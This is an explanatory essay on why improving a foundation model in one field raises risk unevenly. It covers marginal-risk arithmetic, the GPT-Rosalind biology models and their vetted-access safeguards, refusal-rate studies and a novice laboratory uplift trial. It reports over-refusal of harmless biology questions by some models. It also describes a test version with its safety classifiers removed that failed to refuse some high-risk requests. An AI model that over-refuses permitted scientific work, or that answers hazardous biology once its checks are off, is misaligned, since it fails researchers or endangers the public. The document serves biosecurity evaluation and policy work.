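# Why making a foundation model better in one field can raise its risks unevenly

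## How skill in one field turns into risk

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can use for, or adapt to, many different tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A model's domain capability is how well it does the tasks of one field, such as virology, finding flaws in software, or drafting contracts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls these uneven skills "jagged" because leading systems do well at some hard tasks and fail at others that look simpler.

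A model can become better at a particular field, such as biology, when its developer builds a version that is stronger overall. It can also improve through fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller and more specialised dataset. Fine-tuning can be done by the original developer or by a downstream developer, meaning anyone who modifies a model that another organisation built. It is easiest to do unobserved with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, note that a fine-tuned model can gain abilities its original developer did not anticipate.

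Much of the difficulty comes from dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or skill can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Looking for a flaw in a program takes much the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that a legitimate improvement can therefore raise risk unintentionally. The size of the increase varies enormously between fields, and simple arithmetic explains much of the variation.

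### Uplift and marginal risk

A model that can answer a dangerous question may add nothing, because the answer may already be in a textbook or easy to find online. Uplift is the difference between what people achieve with a model and what similar people achieve with the tools they would otherwise use. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, make possible. A model might give large uplift on a task but add almost no marginal risk if nobody who wanted to do harm was stuck on that task.

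*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning any risk foundation models present beyond those society already knows from earlier technologies such as search engines. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) had applied the same idea to open models. Its method is to establish the existing risk and defences, then look for evidence of additional risk.

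According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools. A high score on a hacking or biology test is therefore usually evidence of capability, but doesn't measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what those tools already pose.

The choice of baseline also affects how much risk a new model appears to add. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compiles the threshold wording of three large developers, and OpenAI's measures biological help against the tools available in 2021. A developer who instead compares each new model with the best one already on the market may find only a small increase every time, although enough small increases add up to a large one. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it attributes to a new model risks that its competitors have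 already created.

### Two routes to harm

Misuse is harm that a user causes intentionally. Harm from reliance occurs when well-meaning users harm themselves or others by acting on a wrong answer or by no longer practising a skill. Bommasani and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, between malicious use and malfunctions, in which people use a model as intended and cause harm by accident.

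The routes need separate treatment because improvement affects them differently. A more accurate model is more useful to someone planning a crime. Honest users benefit from fewer errors, but the concern is how they act once they notice that errors have become rare.

### Misuse as a chain of steps

Most harmful projects have several steps, and the project fails if any necessary step fails. A ransomware gang has to get into a company's network, reach the machines that matter and lock them before anyone intervenes. If p₁ is the chance of completing the first step, p₂ the chance of completing the second once the first has succeeded, and so on, then the chance of completing all k steps is their product:

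P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Anterola and colleagues use this product for both cyberattacks and biological weapons. They multiply it by the number of attempts per year and the harm each success causes to get the expected harm. The model's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over the kinds of attack.

In an invented example, a project has five steps. Four are fairly easy, each with a 0.9 chance of success, and one is hard, with a 0.1 chance.

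| What the AI model changes | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9⁴ × 0.1 | about 0.066 |
| Hard step rises to 0.5 | 0.9⁴ × 0.5 | about 0.33 |
| One easy step rises to 1.0 | 0.9³ × 1.0 × 0.1 | about 0.073 |
| All four easy steps rise to 1.0 | 1.0⁴ × 0.1 | 0.10 |

Most attempts fail at the hard step, the bottleneck, so help there changes the outcome most. Raising any step's chance of success from p to p′ multiplies the overall chance by p′/p. Improving a step that already succeeds nine times in ten can multiply the overall chance by 1.11 at most, while improving the hard step, which succeeds one time in ten, can multiply it by up to ten. Even if a model became perfect at the other four steps, nine attempts in ten would still fail.

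Economists know this pattern from weak-link models of production, also called "O-ring" models after the faulty gasket in the space shuttle *Challenger*. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) mentions recent work that uses such models to argue that weak links can limit the productivity gains from AI. Weak links can limit what criminals gain from AI in the same way.

AI may not help attackers most at the steps where they most need help. Anterola and colleagues cite expert estimates that AI helps most with entering a network and running malicious code there. They also cite tests on a simulated corporate network, where AI agents had trouble with later steps, moving between machines and getting data out. The estimates were about ransomware and the tests were about taking over the full network, so the comparison only hints at a mismatch. Still, it is a reason to ask which step of an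 attack AI has made easier before asking how much easier.

The product in the example is exact as long as each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps. But the table also treats the steps as independent, so that changing one probability leaves the others unchanged. Success at real steps tends to be correlated, because a team with the skill for one delicate laboratory procedure probably has the skill for the next. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time on average. If they are independent, a quarter of teams complete both. If half the teams are competent at both and the other half at neither, then half complete both, which is twice what multiplying the averages gives.

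The table also allows only one try at each step. When retries are easy, the hard step is less of a bottleneck, and a model's help with it adds less. With n independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten tries at the hard step raise its chance of success from 0.1 to 0.65, and the project's from 0.066 to about 0.43, with no AI involved. If a model then raises the chance per try from 0.1 to 0.5, the step becomes nearly certain to succeed and the project's chance reaches about 0.66. That is an improvement of roughly half, compared with a fivefold improvement from the same help without retries.

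If an attacker can get in through either a deceptive email or a software flaw, with independent chances of success p₁ and p₂, the overall chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). This is never lower than the chance of success by the better route alone. Anterola and colleagues warn that a chain that leaves out such alternative routes understates the risk.

Fields differ greatly in how easily an attempt can be repeated. Software can repeat some attacks thousands of times in an afternoon, unless a failed attempt alerts the defender. A failed laboratory culture wastes days and materials. AI can change these conditions by automating attempts or doing work that used to require manual skill. Anterola and colleagues therefore regard the protection that physical and hands-on steps now provide in biology as temporary, and as something to monitor rather than rely on.

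### Reliance and the checking of answers

Reliance needs a different formula:

Expected harm = uses × share acted on unchecked × error rate × harm per error

In another invented case, people use a model 1,000 times. At first it is wrong 20% of the time, and because people know this, they act on only 10% of its answers without checking. They therefore act on 100 unchecked answers, 20 of which are wrong. A better model is wrong only 5% of the time, but people come to trust it and act on 60% of its answers without checking. That makes 600 unchecked answers, 30 of which are wrong. The harm rises by half even though the error rate falls by three-quarters. Because errors are a quarter as common as before, unchecked reliance could grow fourfold, to 40%, before harm exceeded its original level. More uses would raise the total further.

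This count includes only errors that come from the model, so it overstates the risk the model adds. Marginal risk depends on what people would have done otherwise. In the example, 500 answers moved from checked to unchecked. If people would have made mistakes in 10% of those cases anyway, the old arrangement produced 50 errors there plus the original 20, and the new total of 30 is a large improvement. If careful checking had let through errors in only 1% of them, the old total was 25 and the new one is worse. The two arrangements are equal when the old error rate in those cases is 2%. The same fall in checking can therefore be harmless for a person with no access to an expert and dangerous inside a profession whose existing checks work well.

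Some effects of an improvement are also not obvious from the formula. The errors that remain may be the hardest to spot. People may use a better model for more important decisions, which raises the harm per error. The share of unchecked answers can also grow because users lose the ability to check them, even if they still want to. Bengio and colleagues define cognitive offloading as reducing one's own mental effort by delegating tasks to other people or external systems. Someone who delegates a task for years may no longer be able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

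### What else makes fields differ

A model's skill matters for misuse only when somebody is both able and willing to apply it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack and splits the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage done. AI raised the estimated risk through all four, and no single one dominated. The estimates are rough, and for most scenarios they came from language models standing in for experts, but the split is still useful. A model that made no individual attack more likely to succeed could still do harm by letting the same gang attack ten times as many companies. Fraud attracts many people because it makes money, whereas very few people want to cause an epidemic, and the fear is that a model will make some of those few capable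 of it.

Severity varies just as widely. Anterola and colleagues estimate that most of the annual harm from cyberattacks comes from many small attacks, none of them close to a catastrophe. In biology, the concern is a single catastrophic event, and there is almost no record of successful, sophisticated modern attacks. Estimates of biological risk therefore remain structured expert opinion, while researchers can use breach reports to correct bad estimates of cyber risk.

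Some harm can be undone. A company may be able to restore its machines from backups, and the parties to a badly drafted contract can sometimes amend it, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it is spreading. Model releases also vary in how reversible they are. A developer can add safeguards to a model on its own servers, or withdraw it, but can do neither for copies that others have downloaded. Anterola and colleagues represent this with a multiplier on expected harm. It is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for access limited to users the developer has vetted, and possibly higher for open weights.

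The same skill may also help defenders. Anterola and colleagues set defensive gains at zero and openly acknowledge how this affects their results. Their central estimate of added cyber harm is $67.9 billion a year, of which about 73% comes from common attacks such as phishing, where they judge defensive AI to be most mature. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the harm from these attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. Both figures rest on the researchers' own assumptions, so the size of the change is more informative than either total. The speed of defence also differs between fields. A software company can sometimes issue a fix within a day, while a new vaccine takes months at best.

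### Measuring skill in a field

Researchers have four main ways to measure a domain capability. Test questions are cheap and easy to repeat, though *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions that accuracy on written tasks may not predict performance in a real laboratory. In practical tasks, the model does part of the work itself. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of such tasks in biology, recommends matching each task to a single step on a path to harm. Trials with people measure uplift directly by comparing a group that has the model with a similar group that has ordinary tools. Records of real use, such as incident reports and usage logs, show what people did with a model after its release, but only where someone noticed.

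### Whether one general score would do

This measuring is expensive, and there is a serious case that much of it is unnecessary. If models that are good at one thing are good at everything, a developer could estimate the risk in each field from a single general score.

This objection has strong statistical support. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, examined 4,272 open models on questions from 56 subjects and found that the median correlation between two subjects was 0.916. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one underlying factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, hid the scores on one workplace benchmark at a time and estimated them from each model's average on eleven others. The average accounted for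 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Using three statistical factors instead of the average raised that to 81%, but this modest gain depended on the statistical method.

How reassuring this is depends on the models and tests involved. About 98% of the models that Xie and colleagues examined were community-made variants of a fairly small number of originals, and all the questions were multiple-choice. Almost any two tests will correlate in a sample that runs from very weak models to strong ones, but the lowest correlation between subjects was still only 0.489. Zhu found that the main factor in his data closely followed release date, so much of the pattern reflects newer models being better at most things. That is little help in comparing two models released in the same month. His twelve benchmarks covered academic, coding and workplace tasks, and none tested for dangerous capabilities.

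Models specialise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that one number per model predicts most benchmark scores well, but it also cites an analysis with a second component that separates out models strong in coding but weak in vision and mathematics. Models can also specialise within a single field. Anterola and colleagues cite an outside estimate that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, was about seven months ahead of trend at developing exploits but less clearly ahead at finding the flaws to exploit.

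This evidence suggests that the objection is mostly right about how general-purpose models will rank on exam-like tests, but it is a much weaker guide to risk. When a task takes a chain of steps, the variation that a general score misses, about a fifth, may affect the step that limits the whole task, where it matters most. Even a perfect correlation would not show what general score a model needs to get past that step, so someone has to establish that threshold at least once for each field.

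Better data could show whether skill in one field needs to be tracked separately from a model's general score. Zhu proposes a two-part procedure that researchers could apply to practical tasks in biology and computer security, using models released at about the same time. They would first remove the trend that comes from release dates and see whether the tests of one field still form a group of their own. They would then hide those tests and see whether several factors predict them better than a plain average of the other scores does. The sample would need to include models that developers had deliberately trained for one field, since a general score is most likely to fail for them. For safety, the size of the average error matters less than whether the general score ever puts a model on the wrong side of a capability threshold, the level of skill at which a developer or a law requires stronger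 safeguards. If it made no such mistakes, separate tracking would be largely wasted effort. Trials with people would then have to show whether the differences that the general score missed change what users can do.

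## GPT-Rosalind, a model trained to be better at biology

GPT-Rosalind is a series of models that OpenAI trains for research in biology and drug discovery. OpenAI named the series after Rosalind Franklin, whose work helped reveal the structure of DNA. It released the first version in April 2026 to approved business customers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), that version beat the company's general model, GPT-5.4, on 6 of the 11 tasks in a biology research benchmark.

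The second version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, is a better case to study because OpenAI published a direct comparison with the model it started from. OpenAI made it by training GPT-5.5, its flagship reasoning model, further on life-science data. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with it on 3 June, describes the new model's abilities outside biology as comparable to GPT-5.5's. OpenAI gave no scores to support this. It also changed both the model's skill and which biology questions it will answer, so the comparison isn't quite a controlled experiment, though it is unusually close to one.

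### Gains on ordinary research tasks

OpenAI compared the two models on four tests of useful work. LabWorkBench contains questions about how changes to a laboratory procedure affect its result, and uses private data that the models can't have seen in training. LifeSciBench consists of research tasks from practising scientists, and outside experts judge the answers. MedChemBench covers turning molecules into drugs, and GeneBench covers long analyses of genetic and related data.

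| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabWorkBench | 63.2% | 55.8% | +7.4 |
| LifeSciBench | 63.4% | 58.8% | +4.6 |
| MedChemBench | 27.5% | 25.1% | +2.4 |
| GeneBench | 21.6% | 20.4% | +1.2 |

Some of the benefit was efficiency. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, reports that the new model used 31% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text a model generates) on GeneBench but about 3% more on LifeSciBench.

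These gains are modest, and OpenAI helped design all four tests. It also uses LifeSciBench to guide the series' development, which makes that score a less independent measure of progress. None of the figures measures uplift, because they compare two models rather than people with and without a model.

### Six tests of dangerous skill

OpenAI ran a separate set of tests for skills that could contribute to severe harm. Four of them deal with practical knowledge:

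- **ProtocolQA Open-Ended** introduces serious errors into published laboratory procedures, describes the failed result and asks for a fix. It has 108 questions.
- **TroubleshootingBench** does something similar with 52 procedures that scientists wrote down from their own laboratory work, with three questions on each. The procedures aren't online, and the answers depend on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing the work.
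- **Biorisk knowledge** is a multiple-choice test of obscure knowledge relevant to the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI wrote it with the firm Gryphon Scientific.
- **Multi-select virology troubleshooting** asks for the causes of failed virus experiments, where several answers may be right. The questions come from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts.

The other two tests deal with design. In the protein-binding test, the model receives five similar candidate proteins, all rated as promising by existing design software, and must identify which ones actually attach to a target. In the DNA-design test, it writes DNA sequences meant to attach strongly to proteins that control genes, and its designs are compared with those of a free design tool.

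OpenAI also tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which gets roughly ten times as much computation per answer.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.73% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 53.31% | 44.1% | 49.58% |
| Biorisk knowledge | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.67% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.34% |
| Protein binding | 3.13% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
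| DNA design | 13.64% | 13.82% | 16.5% |

OpenAI writes that Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on everything except virology, but its tables also show Rosalind slightly behind on ProtocolQA and DNA design. Both of those gaps are small enough to treat as ties. The ProtocolQA gap is about one question out of 108, and in DNA design Rosalind succeeded on 75 of 550 tasks while GPT-5.5 succeeded on 76.

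OpenAI explains the virology result by saying that it did not specifically train Rosalind on virology or on creating biological threats. A company can evidently make a model better at drug chemistry and laboratory work without making it better at troubleshooting virus experiments, so "biology" is too broad a name for what improved. The 2.5-point shortfall is small and OpenAI published no margins of error, so it is weak evidence that the training made the model worse at virology.

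The largest gain, 9.2 points, came on TroubleshootingBench. The test has 156 questions, so chance alone could easily move a score by four points in either direction, and a rough calculation puts the gap at about 1.6 standard errors. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that suggests because both models answered the same questions, and the LabWorkBench result also supports it. The largest gains on the useful tests and on the risk tests were both in working out what went wrong in a laboratory. This ability is dual-use, because drug companies want help with such problems and tacit knowledge is one of the things that people without laboratory experience most lack.

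### Why the level of concern was 50%

OpenAI proposed a score of 50% correct on the protein-binding test as its threshold for concern. One weak step in the chain described earlier can hold back a whole project, so OpenAI expects a real change in what people can do only once the success rate at each step is fairly high. Rosalind scored 3.13%, far below the threshold.

The argument supports a high threshold better than it supports 50% in particular. A project with five steps that each succeed half the time succeeds about 3% of the time, which suggests that 50% may be too low to matter. But if four of the steps already work reliably, raising the fifth step's success rate from 5% to 25% makes the project five times as likely to succeed, even though the model stays below the threshold.

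The scores are also hard to interpret because OpenAI gave the models four attempts at each task and reports how often at least one was right. If the attempts are independent, a model that is right only 16% of the time on each would score 50%. Exactly one of the five candidates works in every task, so a model given this information could pass 59% of the tasks by picking one at random on each attempt. OpenAI prevents this by not telling the models how many candidates work. All three models scored far below 59%, which suggests that they usually marked several candidates as working, or none. If so, the score could miss some ability to rank the candidates, which would be useful to a laboratory that can test the top few.

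### More computation can replace some of the training

GPT-5.5 Pro did better than Rosalind on four of the six risk tests. Two of those leads were under one point, but it was ahead by about four points on virology and about three on DNA design. Even on TroubleshootingBench, where Rosalind did best, the extra computation raised GPT-5.5's score by 5.5 points, about three-fifths of the gain Rosalind got from its training.

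A regulator who watched only for models with special training in biology would miss models that reach similar scores by using more computation per question. The amount of computation a customer can buy per question therefore also affects biological risk. An evaluator who tests a model with little computation may underestimate its abilities. OpenAI published no scores for Rosalind with the larger amount of computation, so it is unclear how far the gains from training and computation add up.

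### Willingness to answer

The most important change may be in what the model refuses to answer, rather than in its scores. GPT-5.5 refuses some biology questions as too dangerous. OpenAI trained Rosalind "not to refuse sophisticated biology queries", and instead relies mainly on checking who gets access.

The best public evidence on how often ordinary models refuse comes from SecureBio. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) asked 52 models 542 questions written by specialists, ten times each. The questions fall into three tiers. The first covers narrow, potentially catastrophic topics that the researchers think a model should refuse to discuss with almost anyone. The second covers dual-use research that they would let models discuss with verified scientists, and the third covers harmless biology, including harmless questions about alarming subjects. GPT-5.5 refused 67.2%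 of the questions in the first two tiers in May 2026 and 52.3% when the researchers repeated the test on 2 July. It answered nearly all the harmless questions both times.

Ending refusals can add more correct answers than a gain in skill. Suppose a scientist asks 100 advanced questions. GPT-5.5 refuses half of them and gets 44% of the rest right, its rate on TroubleshootingBench. The scientist gets 22 correct answers. If the model stopped refusing but learned nothing new, the scientist would get 44, a gain of 22. Rosalind's higher accuracy would add another 9, bringing the total to 53.

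The figure of one half is an assumption, because OpenAI's card gives no refusal rate for either model on questions like these. Rosalind still refuses requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. For a scientist who asks only routine questions, the change makes almost no difference, since GPT-5.5 rarely refused those. But for advanced dual-use work, comparing only the test scores would probably understate how much more Rosalind helps than GPT-5.5.

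Refusals can also distort the scores. If GPT-5.5 declined some of OpenAI's test questions, part of Rosalind's apparent gain in skill would come from a greater willingness to answer. The card doesn't explain how OpenAI counted refusals. SecureBio leaves refused questions out when it scores a model's knowledge, so a refusal isn't mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

### Checking organisations instead of blocking answers

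OpenAI gave both Rosalind and GPT-5.5 an overall rating of "High" in biology, a level at which its safety framework requires stronger safeguards. But the two models' safeguards differ a great deal. OpenAI uses automated monitors that can block a potentially unsafe answer as the model produces it, but only with its widely available flagship models and not with Rosalind.

OpenAI instead relies mostly on trusted access, which limits who can use the model. An organisation must show that it does legitimate research with a public benefit, has proper oversight and can control who uses the model. OpenAI checks that applicants outside government are genuine businesses and screens them for compliance. Approved customers must limit use to people with a legitimate need, remove access when that need ends and guard against misuse by their own staff.

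The second safeguard is training the model to refuse weaponisation requests. The third is monitoring. Programs called classifiers flag text that suggests possible misuse, along with other signals about the account, and specialists may review the results. OpenAI can then ask the customer for an explanation, or restrict or withdraw access. Contracts add security requirements.

The case for this arrangement is that a developer often can't tell from the text of a question whether answering it is safe. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker might ask for the same thing in the same words, so a filter that checks only the text will either block the researcher or help the attacker. Knowing who is asking gives the developer information that even a better filter couldn't get from the text.

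Strict filters do make models less useful to scientists. In the BioTIER tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the hazardous questions, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that in a later test, on 29 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless questions.

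Some of the refusals of harmless questions are avoidable, however. A week later the same model answered 56.7% of the harmless questions and still refused about 99% of the hazardous ones. Between May and July, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of the hazardous questions to refusing 73.5%, while answering almost as many of the harmless ones as before. Better filters can therefore let through a good part of the harmless questions that clumsy ones block, which weakens the argument for vetting users. The argument still holds for dual-use questions, where the filter isn't making a mistake and the right answer depends on who is asking.

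### Where vetting can fail

Marshall and colleagues recommend giving verified scientists access under their institutions' oversight. They acknowledge that people share passwords, institutions vary in how well they supervise staff, and impostors can fake an affiliation. Even a perfect identity check would not reveal what someone intends to do.

The last problem, misuse by insiders, seems the hardest. OpenAI approves organisations, and each organisation then decides which of its staff get access. This vetting keeps out most people with no laboratory experience, who are the main worry when a model can explain things that used to take years to learn, but it lets in people who have equipment, materials and training. An insider needs less help than a beginner, but help with the one step they can't do could matter more, because most of the other steps towards causing harm are already easy for them.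 Which effect is larger depends on how many insiders would want to cause mass harm. That number is probably very small, and nobody has a good way to estimate it.

That risk becomes harder to keep small as the number of approved organisations grows. If, for illustration, each organisation had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of someone seriously misusing its account, the chance of at least one such case in a year would be about 5% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 1,000. Very few of those cases would lead to an outbreak, but vetting has to become stricter as organisations are added to keep the total risk from rising.

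Monitoring helps most when misuse takes a long time. A project that needs hundreds of questions over several months gives reviewers many chances to notice something odd, but if one answer solves the attacker's problem, withdrawing access the next day is too late. This is the main drawback of giving up real-time blocking. OpenAI could reduce it by blocking only the small set of requests that no approved customer should make, but it relies on the model to refuse those.

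How much the vetting protects anyone also depends on what people can get elsewhere. Someone OpenAI turns away can use the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, the least restrictive model in the BioTIER tests, which answered 379 of the 398 hazardous questions. But BioTIER measures whether a model gave a substantive answer, not whether the answer was correct. Rosalind's marginal risk comes from what it gets right that freely available models get wrong, and no published test measures that directly. If the open models caught up, vetting Rosalind's users would inconvenience scientists and protect very little.

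### Wider access and GPT-Rosalind-6

With the June release, OpenAI opened applications to eligible organisations worldwide. It ended the "research preview" on 11 September and began charging its published prices on 5 October. It also offers a managed workspace to qualified organisations without a business account, which makes it easier for smaller institutions to join.

Some of the new users work on defence. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that pays for approved developers of pandemic preparedness tools to use the model, and also gives access to selected US government and allied partners. An early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, helps laboratories and companies prevent unsafe orders of DNA. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how the model could help scientists find candidate treatments for new threats, and the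 Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations is working on developing vaccines faster. If these projects succeed, their benefits should be weighed against the added risk. So far OpenAI has described the partners' plans but has not reported any measured effect on preparedness.

GPT-Rosalind-6 followed in October. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) keeps the four tests of practical knowledge and replaces the protein-binding and DNA-design tests with four new ones, mostly about predicting how particular proteins and viruses behave. The addendum still lists trusted access first among the safeguards.

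OpenAI has also been moving its tests of general models closer to research. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several that were new to him. In one, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it invents methods for computational biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. Twenty-one results is a small sample, but the ability is worth testing. A model that can identify which experiments are worth running saves researchers time, and a test of facts would not measure that.

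### General models catch up

Reserving a specialist model for vetted users and giving everyone else a general model only works while the specialist is clearly ahead. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence that the designs attached to five different targets. Designing a protein is a different task from picking the one that works out of five similar candidates, so these results can't be compared with the near-zero scores from June. They do show a general model doing work that people would have expected to need a specialist.

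SecureBio's tests of another general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, are more directly relevant to trusted access. OpenAI gave SecureBio several versions of the model before its public release on 17 November, including one with the biological classifiers switched off and one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, found no sudden jump in biological skill. The model scored about 61% on a virology test, roughly three points higher than GPT-6 Astra, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. It did worse than earlier models on two other biology tests.

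The more serious finding was that the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra without classifiers refused 2.1% of one set of high-risk requests. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request in the set, even with the classifiers off. The versions with full safeguards blocked them all, so an ordinary user would have noticed no difference. SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October and received updated versions a week later. The new version without classifiers refused the whole set.

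SecureBio says that a developer might switch off classifiers for trusted customers, and that attackers might find ways around them. OpenAI had already chosen not to use real-time blocking for Rosalind, so the model's own refusals are the only automatic safeguard against giving an approved user a dangerous answer. SecureBio's result is about a different model and doesn't show that Rosalind has the same fault, but it does show that refusals can almost disappear from one model to the next while the version most people use still looks safe. Developers therefore need to test the trusted-access version of each new model separately, with the same safeguards switched off as for its customers.

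## Trials of AI help for people new to the laboratory

Measuring uplift takes a trial with people, so GPT-Rosalind's test scores can't do it. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR says biology still needed a trial because nobody knew at the time whether AI could help beginners do laboratory work they couldn't do without it.

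### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people and randomly assign each one to an AI group or a control group. If people chose for themselves, the most motivated might all choose AI, and their effort would look like a benefit of the model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody thought to measure. The control group gets the tools people would otherwise use, usually the internet.

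Before the trial, the researchers register a primary outcome, the one result by which they will judge the trial. If they measured thirty things and chose which result to emphasize afterwards, they would usually find a difference somewhere by luck. They also count all participants in their assigned groups, including those who drop out, because people who stay may differ from people who leave.

A simple measure of uplift is the ratio of the two success rates:

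Ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

In a hypothetical trial, 15 of 100 people succeed with AI and 10 of 100 without it. The ratio of the success rates is 1.5, but that could be because a few people had a good or bad week. Researchers therefore calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that would capture the true ratio in about 95 of every 100 repeated trials. Here the interval runs from about 0.7 to 3.2. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, it would run from about 1.2 to 1.9.

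The smaller trial's interval includes 1, which means no difference, so the researchers would report no statistically significant effect, or a null result. The interval also includes 3, so AI might have tripled the success rate, though a null result is easy to misread as proof that AI did nothing. For safety, the top of the interval is often more useful, because it is roughly the largest effect the trial has not ruled out.

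A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Power depends on how many people take part and how many succeed. If almost everyone fails in both groups, there are too few successes to compare.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it from June to August 2025 with 153 people, most of them undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, though half came from biological subjects.

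An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. The internet group could watch videos and read websites and forums, but couldn't ask anyone for help. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment.

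Participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid (pipetting), growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. Participants could retry a task as often as they liked.

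Participants knew whether they could use AI, but the staff who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under code names, without separating them by group. After the study ended, the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production because the original was unrealistic with the materials they had provided, but they made this change before learning who was in which group.

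The primary outcome was completing all three middle tasks, which together model the core of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | Difference in points (95% interval) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
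| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | +4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% | +6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10.4% | 6.6% | +3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Every ratio's interval includes 1. The interval for the primary outcome is so wide that AI could have cut the success rate to a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. There were so few successes that two more in the AI group would have put it ahead.

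The researchers had planned for many more successes, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted 12% and 27% for the two groups. At the success rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

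### Signs of a modest benefit

The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture. Averaged over the study period, the AI group succeeded about six days earlier (95% interval 1 to 11 days) and typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, a statistically significant ratio of 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63).

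That result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 19%. They also tested only for improvement, so a smaller gain could count as significant. Finally, they left out people with poor attendance, which partly undoes the random assignment, although 64 people remained in each group.

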